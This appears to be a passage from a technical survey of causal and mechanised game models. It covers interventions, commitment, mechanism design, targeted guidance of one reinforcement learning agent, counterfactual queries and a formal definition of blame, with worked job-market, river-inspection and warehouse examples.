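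The logical graph matters only for the copy. In a physical causal graph, the shared source code is a common cause of both agents' rules, so intervening on one rule leaves the other unchanged. In a logical graph, the intervention changes what the code produces everywhere, including in the copy. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a formal theory of how to learn the effects of such interventions from observation or experiment, even in principle. This is a serious weakness of functional decision theory, since the agent must know those effects to apply it.

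The transparent version also shows why cycles among the original variables are worse than cycles among mechanisms. If the prediction depended on the decision, and the agent saw the prediction before deciding, they would form a loop. An agent who took one box only when the million was missing would always make the prediction wrong, contradicting the assumption that the predictor is accurate. No such loop arises if the prediction depends on the agent's decision rule instead.

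Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, objects that MacDermott and colleagues don't formally separate what the agent expects from what is objectively likely. Sjölander adds one variable for the agent's own model of the world and another for its decision theory. Assuming the relevant models are correct, one can then ask which theory would give the best average payoff if everyone adopted it. In Newcomb's problem, evidential decision theory does better than causal decision theory if switching people from evidential to causal would raise the probability that the predictor predicts "both boxes" by more than 0.1 percentage points. If the predictor relied only on age and education, the switch would not affect the prediction, and causal decision theory would do better.

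### Do the agents know the parameters?

A mechanised game doesn't separate beliefs from facts in this way. An arrow from Θ_T to the firm's rule means the firm responds to the true proportion of hard workers. Hammond and colleagues assume that all agents know the parameters. They call this a common prior assumption and say that one could relax it, though doing so would add complications.

The assumption can reverse the result. Suppose nobody goes to university and half of all workers are hard-working, but the firm believes that only a quarter are. The firm expects −3/4 from hiring and −1/4 from rejecting, so it rejects everybody. Its true expected payoff is then −1/2, whereas hiring everybody would have given it 1/2. The mechanised game predicts that the firm hires everybody, because its best-response relation uses the true proportion.

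Ordinary ignorance is easier to represent. If the firm isn't sure whether the proportion is a half or a quarter, the modeller can add a chance variable for the state of the labour market and leave out the arrow from it to the firm's decision. All agents must still agree on how likely each state is.

Adding a variable for the firm's estimate, as Sjölander does for individual agents, would correct the prediction of the firm's behaviour. But the worker's best response depends on the firm's rule, so the worker would have to know the firm's estimate as well as the true proportion. If the worker could be wrong about that estimate, the model would need another variable for what the worker believes about the firm's beliefs, and so on. Sjölander's framework avoids this regress by assuming that agents act independently. A model of agents who disagree about the game and know it must explicitly represent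 their beliefs about each other.

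## Interventions in causal games

The arrows in a MAID only have to reproduce the right probabilities. To predict what happens when someone changes the game from outside, they also have to point from causes to effects. Hammond and colleagues define a causal game as a MAID that becomes a causal Bayesian network whatever policies the agents adopt. If an intervention fixes some variables, every other variable must keep its probability table or decision rule.

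### A MAID that is not a causal game

Suppose the firm in the job-market game also receives a school report on each worker. Four fifths of hard-working people and one fifth of lazy people have good reports. Half of all reports are therefore good, and a worker with a good report is hard-working with probability 4/5. A modeller could draw the arrow between temperament (T) and the report (S) in either direction:

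```
Causal game:    T ───> S ───> D²
MAID only:      T <─── S ───> D²
```

The other arrows are the same in both graphs. With suitable probability tables, the two graphs give the same joint distribution under every policy profile, so both are valid MAIDs and they have the same equilibria. But if the school starts giving everybody a good report, the proportion of hard-working workers stays at 1/2 in the first graph and rises to 4/5 in the second. The second result is wrong, because changing a worker's report doesn't change the worker's character.

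This freedom exists only for paths between variables that are not decisions. The tables in a MAID must hold for every decision rule, so a MAID already treats a decision as something the agent sets from outside. For this reason, Hammond and colleagues place MAIDs between the first and second levels of Pearl's hierarchy.

### Why answers are sets

Because a game can have several rational outcomes, Hammond and colleagues define the answer to a question about probabilities as a set. For the probability of x after observing z, it is

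Pr^R(x | z) = { Pr^π(x | z) : π is a rational outcome and Pr^π(z) > 0 }

The condition Pr^π(z) > 0 removes any outcome in which the observation could not have occurred. For an intervention I, the set is

Pr^R(x_I) = { Pr^π(x_I) : π is a rational outcome given I }

To get a yes-or-no answer, one has to specify whether the question is about every equilibrium or at least one. In the job-market game, the worker's expected payoff is 5, 4 or 7/2, depending on the equilibrium, so it is at least 7/2 in every equilibrium but more than 4 in only some. One can also report the lowest and highest values, or assign probabilities to the policy profiles. If there are no rational outcomes, any claim about every equilibrium is trivially true.

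Like a settable system, the model in *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) includes a rule that selects one equilibrium, so it can give a single answer. If the rule always selected the equilibrium workers prefer, the answer would be 5.

### Observing an action and observing a rule

Suppose we observe that a worker went to university. This rules out the equilibria where nobody goes. In the equilibria where half of the hard-working workers go, the graduate must be hard-working and gets the job, for a payoff of 5 − 1 = 4. In the equilibria where everybody goes, the firm also hires every graduate, but the worker may be lazy, so the expected payoff is 5 − 3/2 = 7/2. The answer is the set of these expected payoffs, {7/2, 4}.

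Suppose we instead learn the worker's whole decision rule, which is to go to university regardless of temperament. Only the equilibria where everybody goes contain this rule, so the answer is {7/2}. Seeing one graduate leaves two families of equilibria possible, and in one of them it also reveals the graduate's temperament. Learning the rule excludes one of these families but reveals nothing about any particular worker's temperament.

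### Pre-policy and post-policy interventions

Agents know of a pre-policy intervention when they choose their policies, so they can adapt to it. To find its effect, one applies the intervention to the game and then solves the modified game. A post-policy intervention happens after the agents have chosen their policies, so they keep following them. One therefore solves the original game first, then applies the intervention with those policies held fixed.

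A mechanised game can represent both pre-policy and post-policy interventions. A pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism variable, and its effects reach the agents' decision rules through the arrows between mechanisms. If the intervention targets a decision rule, it replaces that decision's rationality relation, for example with an instruction to follow one particular rule. A post-policy intervention changes an ordinary variable and leaves the decision rules as they were, because no arrows lead from ordinary variables back to the mechanisms.

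*Discovering Agents* (2022) uses the same distinction and notes that agents adapt according to some principle of rationality. Predicting the effect of a pre-policy intervention therefore requires assuming that the arrows are causal and also that the rationality relations correctly describe how the agents would respond to the change.

### A lottery that the firm knows about

Suppose the government decides who goes to university by lottery, so that every worker goes with probability 1/2, whether hard-working or lazy. The firm knows this when it sets up its hiring system. A degree then reveals nothing about temperament, and every applicant is hard-working with probability 1/2. This is above the firm's threshold of 1/3, so it hires everybody. University costs the average student 3/2 and half of the workers go, so the worker's expected payoff is

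5 − 1/2 × 3/2 = 17/4

This is the only answer, even though the original game has three families of equilibria. The worker no longer has a choice, and the firm has only one best response to the lottery.

Observing the same rule instead of imposing it would give an empty set of answers, because no equilibrium of the original game has hard-working and lazy people each going to university half the time.

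### Sending a worker to university in secret

Suppose someone forces a worker to go to university after the firm has chosen its hiring rule. The firm doesn't know this, so it treats the worker like any other graduate. The worker is as likely to be lazy as anyone else, so the expected cost is 3/2.

In the equilibria where some or all workers go to university, the firm hires every graduate, and the forced worker expects 5 − 3/2 = 7/2. In the equilibria where nobody goes, the firm may hire a graduate with any probability q from 0 to 1. The forced worker then expects

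5q − 3/2

As q goes from 0 to 1, this takes every value from −3/2 to 7/2, so the full answer is the interval [−3/2, 7/2]. Hammond and colleagues print only the two endpoints, {−3/2, 7/2}, in both the preprint and the journal version, although their list of equilibria allows any q. The endpoints are the correct lower and upper bounds, but the two-element set wrongly excludes the values between them. For example, the forced worker expects exactly 1 in an equilibrium with q = 1/2.

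The interval is wide because the intervention creates a situation that never arises in equilibrium, and the best-response relation doesn't restrict what the firm does there. Asking how the firm should treat someone who went to university by mistake doesn't necessarily narrow the interval, because the answer depends on who makes such mistakes. If lazy workers make them twice as often as hard-working ones, a third of these graduates are hard-working. The firm is then indifferent between hiring and rejecting them, so q can still take any value.

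### Comparing payoffs before and after

There is no equilibrium in which a post-policy intervention that forces the worker to go to university makes the worker better off. The policies stay the same under such an intervention, so we can compare the worker's expected payoff before and after it for each equilibrium. Where nobody would otherwise go, the payoff changes from 5 to 5q − 3/2, a loss of at least 3/2. Where half of the hard-working go, it falls from 4 to 7/2, and where everybody goes, it doesn't change. This is more informative than comparing the set of payoffs before the intervention with the set afterwards, because that comparison doesn't match payoffs from the same equilibrium.

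After a pre-policy intervention, the new equilibria may not correspond to the old ones. Workers get 17/4 under the lottery, compared with 5, 4 or 7/2 in the original equilibria, so whether the lottery helps them depends on which equilibrium they were in before.

Either change could be public or secret. The table shows the worker's expected payoff in each case:

| | Firm doesn't know | Firm knows |
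|---|---|---|
| Everybody has to go to university | −3/2 to 7/2 | 7/2 |
| A lottery sends half of each type | 7/4 to 17/4 | 17/4 |

If the lottery is secret, the firm keeps its old rule. If that rule is to hire all non-graduates and to hire graduates with probability q, the worker's expected payoff is 5(1 + q)/2 − 3/4, which ranges from 7/4 to 17/4. The other equilibria give values in the same range. In this game, the firm's ignorance can only hurt workers, because a firm that knows about either change hires everybody.

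### Knowledge and the order of play

Hammond and colleagues distinguish pre-policy from post-policy interventions by what agents know when they choose their policies, not by the order of play. In the example of secret compulsion, the worker goes to university before the firm decides whether to hire them, and the firm sees the degree. The intervention is still post-policy, because the firm chose its rule for graduates without knowing that anybody would be forced to become one. A tax on wages takes effect only at the end of the game, but it is a pre-policy intervention if everyone hears about it before choosing their policies.

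In a causal game, an agent can respond only to variables with arrows into its decision, using a rule it has already chosen. It therefore cannot become suspicious during play, as a real firm might if it had never seen a graduate and one applied. To represent a firm that considers whether applicants were forced to go to university, the modeller must include compulsion as a chance variable from the start. The firm can then choose a rule that allows for that possibility.

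Earlier work by Dawid represented a change to a variable's table as a change to its mechanism variable. Hammond and colleagues warn that the two operations can have very different effects when there are several agents, but call them essentially equivalent for one agent with sufficient recall. The claim about one agent seems too strong. In the background section's example, a gardener who can't observe the rain always waters when the chance of rain is 30%, and expects a payoff of 8 (10 for green grass minus 2 for water). If the chance of rain rises to 90% without the gardener knowing, the gardener still waters and gets 8. A gardener who knows about the change stops watering and expects 9. The two operations are equivalent only if the change wouldn't affect the agent's choice of rule.

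### When only some agents know

In many real cases, some agents know about a change and others don't. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* extends the framework to such cases by letting a query specify which interventions are visible to which agents.

The river game without a sensor shows why this is useful. The background section gives the effect of a higher fine (−10 instead of −4) when neither agent knows about it and when both do. The table adds the cases where only one agent knows. An agent who doesn't know about the change is assumed to keep its old equilibrium policy, and an agent who does know is assumed to also know whether the other one does.

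| Who knows about the higher fine | Probability of dumping | Probability of inspection | Factory's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/4 | 1/3 | −1/2 |
| Both | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Only the factory | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Only the agency | 1/4 | anything from 0 to 1 | −5/2 to 1/2 |

If the factory alone knows about the higher fine, it expects the agency to keep inspecting a third of the time. Dumping would then have an expected payoff of 2 × 2/3 − 10 × 1/3 = −2, so the factory treats its waste. This is the only case in which the higher fine reduces dumping.

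If only the agency knows about the higher fine, the factory still dumps a quarter of the time. The agency's payoffs haven't changed, so it is indifferent between inspecting and staying away, and any probability q of inspection is a best response. The factory's expected payoff is 1/2 − 3q, which can be anywhere from −5/2 to 1/2, even though the original game and the game with the higher fine each have only one equilibrium.

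### Building interventions from simple steps

There are too many ways to change a game to consider each one separately. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* gives a small set of primitive interventions, and inverses that undo them, from which one can build all the others.

For example, the secret university lottery first removes the arrow from temperament to the worker's decision, then replaces the worker's rule with a fair coin toss. Restoring the arrow and the original rule undoes the lottery. The public lottery makes the same change at the level of mechanisms. It removes the arrows pointing to the worker's decision rule and fixes that rule, but the firm's rule can still change in response.

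Other interventions add an arrow. Suppose the firm acquires a test that reveals each applicant's temperament, which adds an arrow from T to the firm's decision. The arrow has no effect if the firm keeps its old hiring rule, which doesn't use the test result. If the firm knows about the test but workers don't, the firm hires exactly the hard-working applicants, while workers still go to university as before. The worker's expected payoff is then 5/2 where nobody goes to university, 9/4 where half of the hard-working go, and 1 where everybody goes. In the last case, going to university lowers lazy workers' payoff and no longer gets them a job.

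The paper proves that its set of primitives is sound and complete. Soundness means that the primitives are legitimate operations on causal games, so applying them produces another causal game in which one can ask the same kinds of question. Completeness means that one can express any intervention in a causal game as a combination of primitives. For s-reachability, the same terms described how well a test on the graph detects strategic relevance. Neither property of the primitives guarantees that the original arrows are causally correct. If the modeller wrongly draws the arrow from school reports to temperament, valid operations will still lead to the conclusion that forged reports make people hard-working.

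The paper also gives an algorithm for answering interventional queries. Each run samples one rational outcome, so it returns one answer instead of the whole set. For the worker forced to go to university, a run might return 7/2 without showing that −3/2 is also possible. A sampled outcome can prove that something happens in some equilibrium, or disprove a claim that it happens in every equilibrium. Proving such a claim requires a complete list of the equilibria or an argument that covers them all, such as the derivation of 5q − 3/2 above.

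## Designing a game by intervening on it

So far, we have used interventions to predict the effects of changing a game. A designer instead starts with the behaviour they want and looks for a change that makes self-interested agents adopt it.

### Commitment

An agent commits if it fixes its policy before the other agents choose theirs, and they know that policy. In a mechanised game, this is a pre-policy intervention on the agent's own decision rule. The agent that commits is the leader, the others are followers, and the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium.

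*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* illustrates this with a game from Letchford and Conitzer. Each cell gives the leader's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Without commitment, the leader always does better with top, so the follower plays left and the leader gets 2. If the leader publicly commits to bottom, the follower switches to right, and the payoffs rise to 3 for the leader and 2 for the follower. The leader can do better still by randomising. If it plays top with probability p, the follower prefers right as long as p is below 2/3, and the leader expects 3 + p. The best commitment is therefore to play top just under two thirds of the time, which yields almost 11/3. But the follower then expects about 2/3, less than the 1 it gets without commitment.

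The leader gains only if the follower knows about the commitment. If the leader secretly commits to bottom, the follower still plays left and the leader gets 1. (The paper gives 2 for this case, which doesn't match its own payoffs.) The commitment must also be binding, because a leader who expects the follower to play right would rather play top.

In the river game without a sensor, the agency benefits from committing to inspect slightly more than a third of the time. The factory then always treats its waste, and the agency's expected payoff rises from −1/2 to about −1/3. The agency inspects almost exactly as often as in the ordinary equilibrium, but dumping falls from a quarter of the time to zero. If the agency could commit only to a pure policy, commitment would hurt it, since always inspecting yields −1 and never inspecting yields −2.

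In ordinary matching pennies, committing to a strategy doesn't help. If Alice announces that she will choose heads with probability α, Bob picks the side she is less likely to show, and her expected payoff is −|2α − 1|. Her best commitment is to flip a fair coin, which yields 0, the same as in equilibrium.

### Causal mechanism design

Mechanism design means choosing the rules of a game so that self-interested agents produce a desired result. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* divides the designer's goals into qualitative specifications, which concern the arrows in the mechanised graph, and quantitative ones, which concern payoffs and probabilities.

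The paper's AI example is the automated hiring system in the job-market game. Suppose the designer wants the best hiring rule not to depend on how workers decide whether to go to university. The designer could fix the hiring rule, for instance by making the system reject everybody, but the paper describes this as against the spirit of mechanism design because it overrides the choice of the agent whose incentives the designer wants to change. The designer could instead send everybody to university. This cuts the arrow from temperament to education, so a degree reveals nothing about temperament, whatever rule workers would have followed. The designer could also hide education from the hiring system.

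All three meet the specification, but solving the resulting games shows that they have very different effects on the worker and the firm:

| Change, known to everybody | Worker's expected payoff | Firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The system rejects all applicants | 0 | −1/2 |
| Everybody goes to university | 7/2 | 1/2 |
| The system cannot see education | 5 | 1/2 |

In the last case, the firm hires everybody because half of applicants are hard-working, so nobody has a reason to pay for university. Hiding the degree guarantees workers the payoff of their best original equilibrium without making the firm worse off. The graph alone shows that the dependence has disappeared, but not which of the three changes is best.

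The paper calls an intervention "incentive invariant" if it leaves the arrows between mechanisms unchanged. Hiding the degree isn't incentive invariant, because it removes the arrow from the worker's rule to the firm's. The paper also measures how robust such an arrow is by the smallest number of ordinary variables a designer has to intervene on to remove it, which is one for this arrow.

As a quantitative specification, suppose the designer wants the chance of getting a job in every new equilibrium to be at least as high as in any old one. Everybody gets a job in the original equilibrium where nobody goes to university, so the new probability has to be 1. The original game fails this test because only 17/20 of all workers are hired in the equilibrium where half of the hard-working go to university. (The paper gives 9/10, which is the figure for hard-working people alone.) The paper proposes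 "EffortVille", where everyone is hard-working, but acknowledges that a government can rarely change people's temperaments. Hiding education also meets the specification, and a government could require that by law.

### Taxes, subsidies and adaptation

Designers can also change payoffs, but they must then account for how the players adapt. In the river game, a higher fine that both sides know about reduces inspections but not dumping, so to reduce dumping the designer has to change the agency's payoffs.

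Suppose the government pays the agency s for each inspection, with s between 0 and 1. The agency is then indifferent between inspecting and staying away if the factory dumps with probability (1 − s)/4. A subsidy of 1/2 therefore halves the probability of dumping, from 1/4 to 1/8. The factory's payoffs haven't changed, so the agency still has to inspect a third of the time to keep the factory indifferent. An analyst who held both policies fixed would predict no change in dumping.

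The subsidy costs 1/6 on average. Deducting this from the agency's new payoff of −1/4 leaves −5/12, which is better than the original −1/2 but worse than the −1/3 available through commitment. The subsidy's advantage is that nobody needs to trust the agency to inspect against its own interest.

A reward can leave agents worse off if only some of them know about it. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* uses a prisoner's dilemma where both prisoners get −1 if they both cooperate and −2 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −5. The designer, who wants long sentences, lets both go free if they both cooperate, but tells only Alice. The paper assumes that Alice now picks either action with equal probability, while Bob still defects. Their expected total payoff falls from −4, when both defect, to −9/2.

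This result requires Alice to be certain that Bob will cooperate. If she thinks there is any chance that he will defect, she does strictly better by defecting. The example therefore works only if she doesn't realise that Bob hasn't heard about the reward.

### Steering one learning agent

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn by trial and error while acting in the same environment. Even when they share a reward, they may settle into a poor equilibrium. Guiding all of them can help, but this can be impractical or impossible. For example, cars from different manufacturers at a junction may have no common channel for instructions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether guiding a single agent is enough if the others adapt to it.

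They illustrate the idea with two companies that share a warehouse. Each company's robots can save space or work fast:

| | B saves space | B works fast |
|---|---|---|
| A saves space | 9, 9 | 3, 6 |
| A works fast | 6, 3 | 5, 5 |

It is an equilibrium for both companies to save space, and another for both to work fast. If the designer gave company A a bonus of more than 2 for saving space, that would be A's best choice whatever B did, and B's best response would be to save space too. Once both were saving space, the designer could withdraw the bonus, because neither company would gain by switching alone.

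In the learning version, the targeted agent gets the shared task reward plus an extra reward for some desired behaviour. An added neural network, the pre-policy module, turns the agent's observations and the extra reward into a guidance signal. Liu and colleagues prove that some setting of this signal maximises the probability of the desired result. This guarantee is weak because the maximum may be no better than giving no guidance.

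Liu and colleagues use relevance graphs to choose a learning method. If the agents' decisions form a cycle, independent learning may fail because each agent is adapting to the others' changing decision rules. Training the agents together is then analogous to solving a whole component of the graph at once. Without a cycle, independent learning should work. In their graphs, decisions form a cycle when no agent receives guidance, but not when one does.

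However, whether the cycle is missing depends on how one draws the graph. If the shared reward depends on everyone's simultaneous actions, s-reachability still marks the other agents' rules as relevant to the targeted agent. In the warehouse, a large enough bonus removes A's actual dependence on B, so s-reachability gives a false positive.

The experiments used two environments. In the first, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding, and the targeted agent got an extra reward for approaching a particular landmark. The second was the two-player version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The targeted agent was penalised for failing to give a hint about a partner's valuable "five" when the convention called for one. A second convention concerned which card to discard. Training took two million steps for most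 of the landmark experiments and a billion for Hanabi, with five random seeds.

Liu and colleagues present the results as learning curves rather than final scores. The table summarises how the targeted method compared with the alternatives:

| Alternative | Targeted method's task reward | Targeted method's success at the extra goal |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | Usually higher | Usually higher |
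| Extra reward without the module | Higher | Similar |
| Guidance for every agent | Similar | Higher |
| LIIR and LAIES, which reward every agent for other behaviour | Higher | Not compared |

With guidance for one agent, independent learning did about as well as joint training in the landmark task, and as well or better in Hanabi. This fits the relevance-graph prediction, but a useful convention could also make learning easier without removing any cycle. The targeted method also received human knowledge about good play that LIIR and LAIES did not, so differences between their results may not be due to targeting. Comparing guidance for one agent with guidance for all is a better test of targeting itself.

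The advantage also shrank when the agents trained on clean observations but faced noisy ones in testing. In another test, one of the three landmark agents moved five times as fast as the others. Steering a normal-speed agent worked slightly better than steering the fast one, so the most capable agent isn't necessarily the best target. Liu and colleagues chose the targets by hand and left open how to choose them systematically.

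### Instinct and leader–follower games

In causal normal-form games, which Maiti, Jain and Bareinboim introduced in 2025, an agent can also choose whether to follow its instinct, ignore it and choose deliberately, or let its choice depend on what its instinct suggests. These options correspond to Pearl's three levels of causal question.

A player's instinct can be valuable if it reflects something the player cannot observe directly. Suppose a hidden switch is equally likely to be up or down, and a player wins 1 for guessing its position correctly. If the player's instinct is right four times in five, following it yields 4/5 on average, while ignoring it yields 1/2. If the instinct is right only one time in five, doing the opposite yields 4/5. A MAID can represent this by treating the instinct as a chance variable that the player observes.

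*Sequential Causal Normal Form Games* (Thumm, 2025) extends these games to leaders and followers and compares the results with ordinary Stackelberg equilibrium. In 50 random games and 50 runs of games designed to favour instinct, such as a prisoner's dilemma with cooperative instincts, total payoffs were identical to those in the ordinary equilibrium. Leaders followed their instincts in 96% of cases, but took the same actions they would have chosen deliberately. A simulation of 240 procurement contracts also found no difference in costs or compliance.

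Thumm explains that a follower responds to the leader's action, whether instinct or deliberation produced it. Thumm concludes from this that equilibrium concepts based on best responses are fundamentally incompatible with any advantage from causal reasoning.

The experiments don't support such a general conclusion, because they show only that instinct added nothing in the games Thumm tried. It can help in other games. Suppose a second player sees the first player's guess about the switch before guessing. If the first player follows an impulse that is right four times in five, the second should copy the guess, and the players' expected total is 8/5. If the first player ignores the impulse, the guess carries no information and the expected total is only 1. Both players are giving best responses, yet instinct raises the total, and the second player has good reason to care how the first one chose.

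### A deterrence game

A designer can also mistake a sign of strength for a cause of success. In an example from Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, a country is militarily strong or weak with equal probability, and sends an adversary either an explicit or a vague threat. The adversary sees both the threat and the country's strength before deciding whether to attack. The country gets 1 if it is not attacked, 0 if it is attacked while strong, and −1 if it is attacked while weak. The adversary gets −1000 for attacking a strong country and 1 for attacking a weak one.

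In one equilibrium, strong countries send explicit threats, weak ones send vague threats, and the adversary attacks only weak countries. A country that we observe sending an explicit threat therefore gets a payoff of 1. But if its allies force it to send an explicit threat whatever its strength, the adversary still attacks if the country is weak, so its expected payoff is 0, the same as without the intervention.

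Hiding the country's strength would work better. Suppose the adversary gets 0 for not attacking. If it can't tell strong countries from weak ones, an attack has an expected payoff of −499.5, so it doesn't attack and the country gets 1. Weak countries can copy any message that strong ones send, so the adversary couldn't use messages to identify the weak ones.

### What a designer has to know

Vonk and colleagues list the information a modeller has to collect, including the agents, their options and payoffs, what each knows when deciding, and the probabilities of chance events. A small error in this information can reverse a recommendation. If only a quarter of workers were hard-working, a firm that couldn't see education would reject everybody, and workers would get a payoff of 0. If the firm could see education, there would be an equilibrium in which all the hard-working workers and two thirds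 of the lazy ones go to university, the firm hires two fifths of graduates and nobody else, and workers have an expected payoff of 1/4.

The designer also needs to know how agents choose their policies and whether they will learn of the change. If the factory doesn't hear about the inspection subsidy, it keeps dumping a quarter of the time. The agency, which does know, now prefers to inspect every time. The factory's expected payoff falls to −1, but the river is no cleaner until the factory finds out and adapts.

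## Counterfactuals in structural causal games

A counterfactual query concerns a particular case that has already happened. For example, if we know that a worker did not go to university, we can ask whether that worker would have done better by going. What we know about the case matters because it is evidence about things that would have been the same either way, such as the worker's temperament.

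Hammond and colleagues define a structural causal game as a causal game in which all randomness comes from exogenous variables. Each ordinary variable has one exogenous variable, and the exogenous variables are independent of each other. Once the agents adopt deterministic decision rules, the game becomes a structural causal model.

The steps of abduction, action and prediction still apply, but games add two difficulties. Assumptions about rationality don't determine how an agent produces its random choices, and they may not determine which equilibrium the agents would have played in the counterfactual world.

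### Random choices as functions of noise

Suppose that a firm hires half of all graduates and half of all non-graduates, and that it has just rejected a non-graduate. Would it have hired the same person with a degree? The answer depends on how the firm randomises:

| The firm's method | Probability that it would have hired the person as a graduate |
|---|---|
| Toss one coin and hire on heads, whatever the applicant's education | 0 |
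| Toss one coin, hire graduates on heads and non-graduates on tails | 1 |
| Toss a separate coin for each level of education | 1/2 |

A firm that picks at random between the two single-coin methods can produce any probability from 0 to 1. All these methods implement the same decision rule, so they give the same results for every prediction and every intervention. No experiment on applicants can distinguish them, because nobody applies both with and without a degree.

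In an ordinary structural model, the modeller supplies the functions. In a game, the agents choose the decision rules, and a rationality relation determines only the probabilities in those rules. Hammond and colleagues therefore propose a convention for modellers who know nothing more about how the agents randomise. Each decision D gets a separate, independent noise variable for every combination of a decision rule π and a decision context pa:

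P(E(π, pa) = d) = π(d | pa), and D = E(π, pa) when the agent uses rule π in context pa

This corresponds to the separate coins in the table. Averaging over the noise gives back the original decision rule, so the game's equilibria don't change. The agents control only their rules, not the noise, so they choose the same kind of object as in a MAID.

The convention assumes that an agent's random choice in one context is independent of what it would have done in another context or under another rule. The action stays the same if the rule and context do, but even a tiny change to the rule leads to a fresh draw. For example, if a firm hires 80% of non-graduates and one of them got the job, the convention implies a 19% chance that this person would not have been hired had the firm hired 81% instead, even though that rule is more generous. A program that hires whenever a random number between 0 and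 1 is below the threshold would certainly still have hired them. Anyone who can read the program should use its actual function instead.

### Which equilibrium would the agents have played?

The answer to a counterfactual query is again a set. For an observation z and an intervention I, it contains one probability for each permitted pair of policy profiles (π, π′):

Pr^R(x_I | z) = { average of Pr^π′(x_I | e) over noise e drawn from Pr^π(e | z) }

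Here π is a rational outcome of the actual game that is consistent with z, and π′ is a rational outcome of the changed game. The two must agree on every decision rule that the modeller treats as unaffected by the intervention.

Under a post-policy intervention, the agents keep all their rules, so π′ equals π. A pre-policy intervention lets agents adapt, and the modeller must decide which rules to carry over from the actual world. Hammond and colleagues describe two principles for this choice, the simplicity principle, under which the modeller carries over no rules and solves the changed game from scratch, and the closest-possible-world principle, under which the modeller carries over as many rules as possible.

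The principles differ if the intervention affects only a side issue. Suppose a café owner in the job-market game decides whether to open near the campus. The owner gains 1 if the worker is a student and loses 1 otherwise, while the worker and the firm don't care about the café. We know the worker's rule is never to go to university, so the café stays closed and the worker gets 5. What would the worker have got if the government had publicly banned the café?

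The simplicity principle gives {5, 4, 7/2}, because the changed game still has all three families of equilibria. The closest-possible-world principle gives {5}, because the café owner's decision rule is not relevant to anyone else's. The second answer is clearly better, since the government has only banned something that wasn't going to happen.

Hammond and colleagues give an algorithm for the closest-possible-world principle. It first keeps every rule that is neither changed by the intervention nor downstream of it in the relevance graph. It then goes through the remaining components of the graph in order, and keeps the rules in a component if the intervention doesn't change their set of rational responses. In the main part of their article, they use the simplicity principle because it is easier to apply and closer to earlier work on cyclic causal models. The choice doesn't affect their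 two job-market examples.

### Would the worker have done better at university?

The first example considers what a worker who didn't go to university would have received if they had gone. Sending the worker to university is a post-policy intervention, so the firm treats them like any other graduate. Observing that the worker didn't go rules out the equilibria in which every worker goes to university.

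If nobody goes to university, staying away reveals nothing about temperament. The worker would therefore have expected 5q − 3/2, the same as a worker sent to university in secret, where q is the probability that the firm hires a graduate. If half of the hard-working go, a non-graduate is hard-working with probability only 1/3. The firm hires every graduate, so the worker would have expected

5 − (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2) = 10/3

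| Equilibrium | What non-graduates expect | What they would have expected at university |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody goes | 5 | 5q − 3/2, which is at most 7/2 |
| Half of the hard-working go | 4 | 10/3 |

On average, then, non-graduates would not have done better at university in any equilibrium. The full set of answers is the interval from −3/2 to 7/2, which includes 10/3.

These recalculated figures differ from the published answer. Hammond and colleagues give {7/2} in the journal version, but their list of equilibria doesn't support it. The value 7/2 is correct only if nobody goes to university and the firm would still have hired every graduate.

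More evidence can narrow the answer. Suppose we also know that the firm rejected the worker. In the equilibria where nobody goes to university, the firm never rejects non-graduates, so we are left with only the equilibria where half of the hard-working workers go. The rejection gives no further information about the worker's temperament, because the firm sees only education. The answer is therefore exactly 10/3, and this worker, who actually got 0, would have done better by going to university.

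None of these results depends on the noise convention. In every equilibrium of this game, the firm always hires applicants with one of the two education levels, so at most one of its choices is random.

The second example concerns a worker whose rule is never to go to university, and asks what they would have got if their rule had been always to go. This is a pre-policy intervention with the same effect as publicly sending everybody to university, so the worker expects 7/2. Here the published answer is correct. (Hammond and colleagues say that the rational outcomes are the same as those in which one observes this rule. In fact there are more of them. A worker who is free to stay away will always go only if the firm hires at most three fifths of non-graduates, but a worker who is bound to the rule goes whatever the firm would do. The payoff is the same because nobody stays away.)

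### Blame

Hammond and colleagues adapt a definition of blame by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. The degree to which an agent is to blame for an event φ, for choosing d instead of d′, is

δ × (S − C) / S

where δ is the amount by which d makes φ more likely than d′ does, or 0 if it doesn't. C is the amount that the agent would have lost by choosing d′, or 0 if it would have lost nothing. The number S sets how much weight such costs have, and must be larger than the cost of any option. As S grows, costs matter less and the degree of blame approaches δ.

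One example has two warehouse robots. The first can move quickly or slowly, and breaks something a third of the time if it moves quickly. The second patrols whenever it sees the first moving quickly. It repairs anything broken, but gets in the first robot's way half the time. The first robot's expected payoff is 2 at either speed, so moving slowly would not have lowered it, and the robot's degree of blame for a breakage is 1/3. If patrols never got in the way, the expected payoff from moving quickly would be 4. Moving slowly would then lower the expected payoff by 2, and with S = 4 the degree of blame would fall to 1/3 × (4 − 2)/4 = 1/6.

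This definition ignores what actually happened. The robot's degree of blame is 1/3 whether or not anything broke, and we can compute it in a causal game without specifying any noise. If we know that something did break, we can draw a stronger counterfactual conclusion, that it certainly would not have broken if the robot had moved slowly.

Hammond and colleagues suggest extending blame to whole policies, to groups of agents and to pre-policy changes. The river game without a sensor shows why pre-policy changes matter. Suppose an agency never inspects but could have inspected half the time. If the factory keeps its equilibrium policy, it dumps a quarter of the time in both cases, so the agency is not to blame for dumping. If the change is pre-policy, the factory knows the agency's policy, so it always dumps when the agency never inspects and never dumps when the agency inspects half the time.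 Inspecting half the time would also have given the agency a payoff of −1/2 instead of −2, so its degree of blame for never inspecting is 1.

### Harm and intention

Hammond and colleagues mention that others have defined harm with causal models, but don't develop a definition for games. On a common account, an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. This is a counterfactual about a particular person, so it can depend on how agents randomise.

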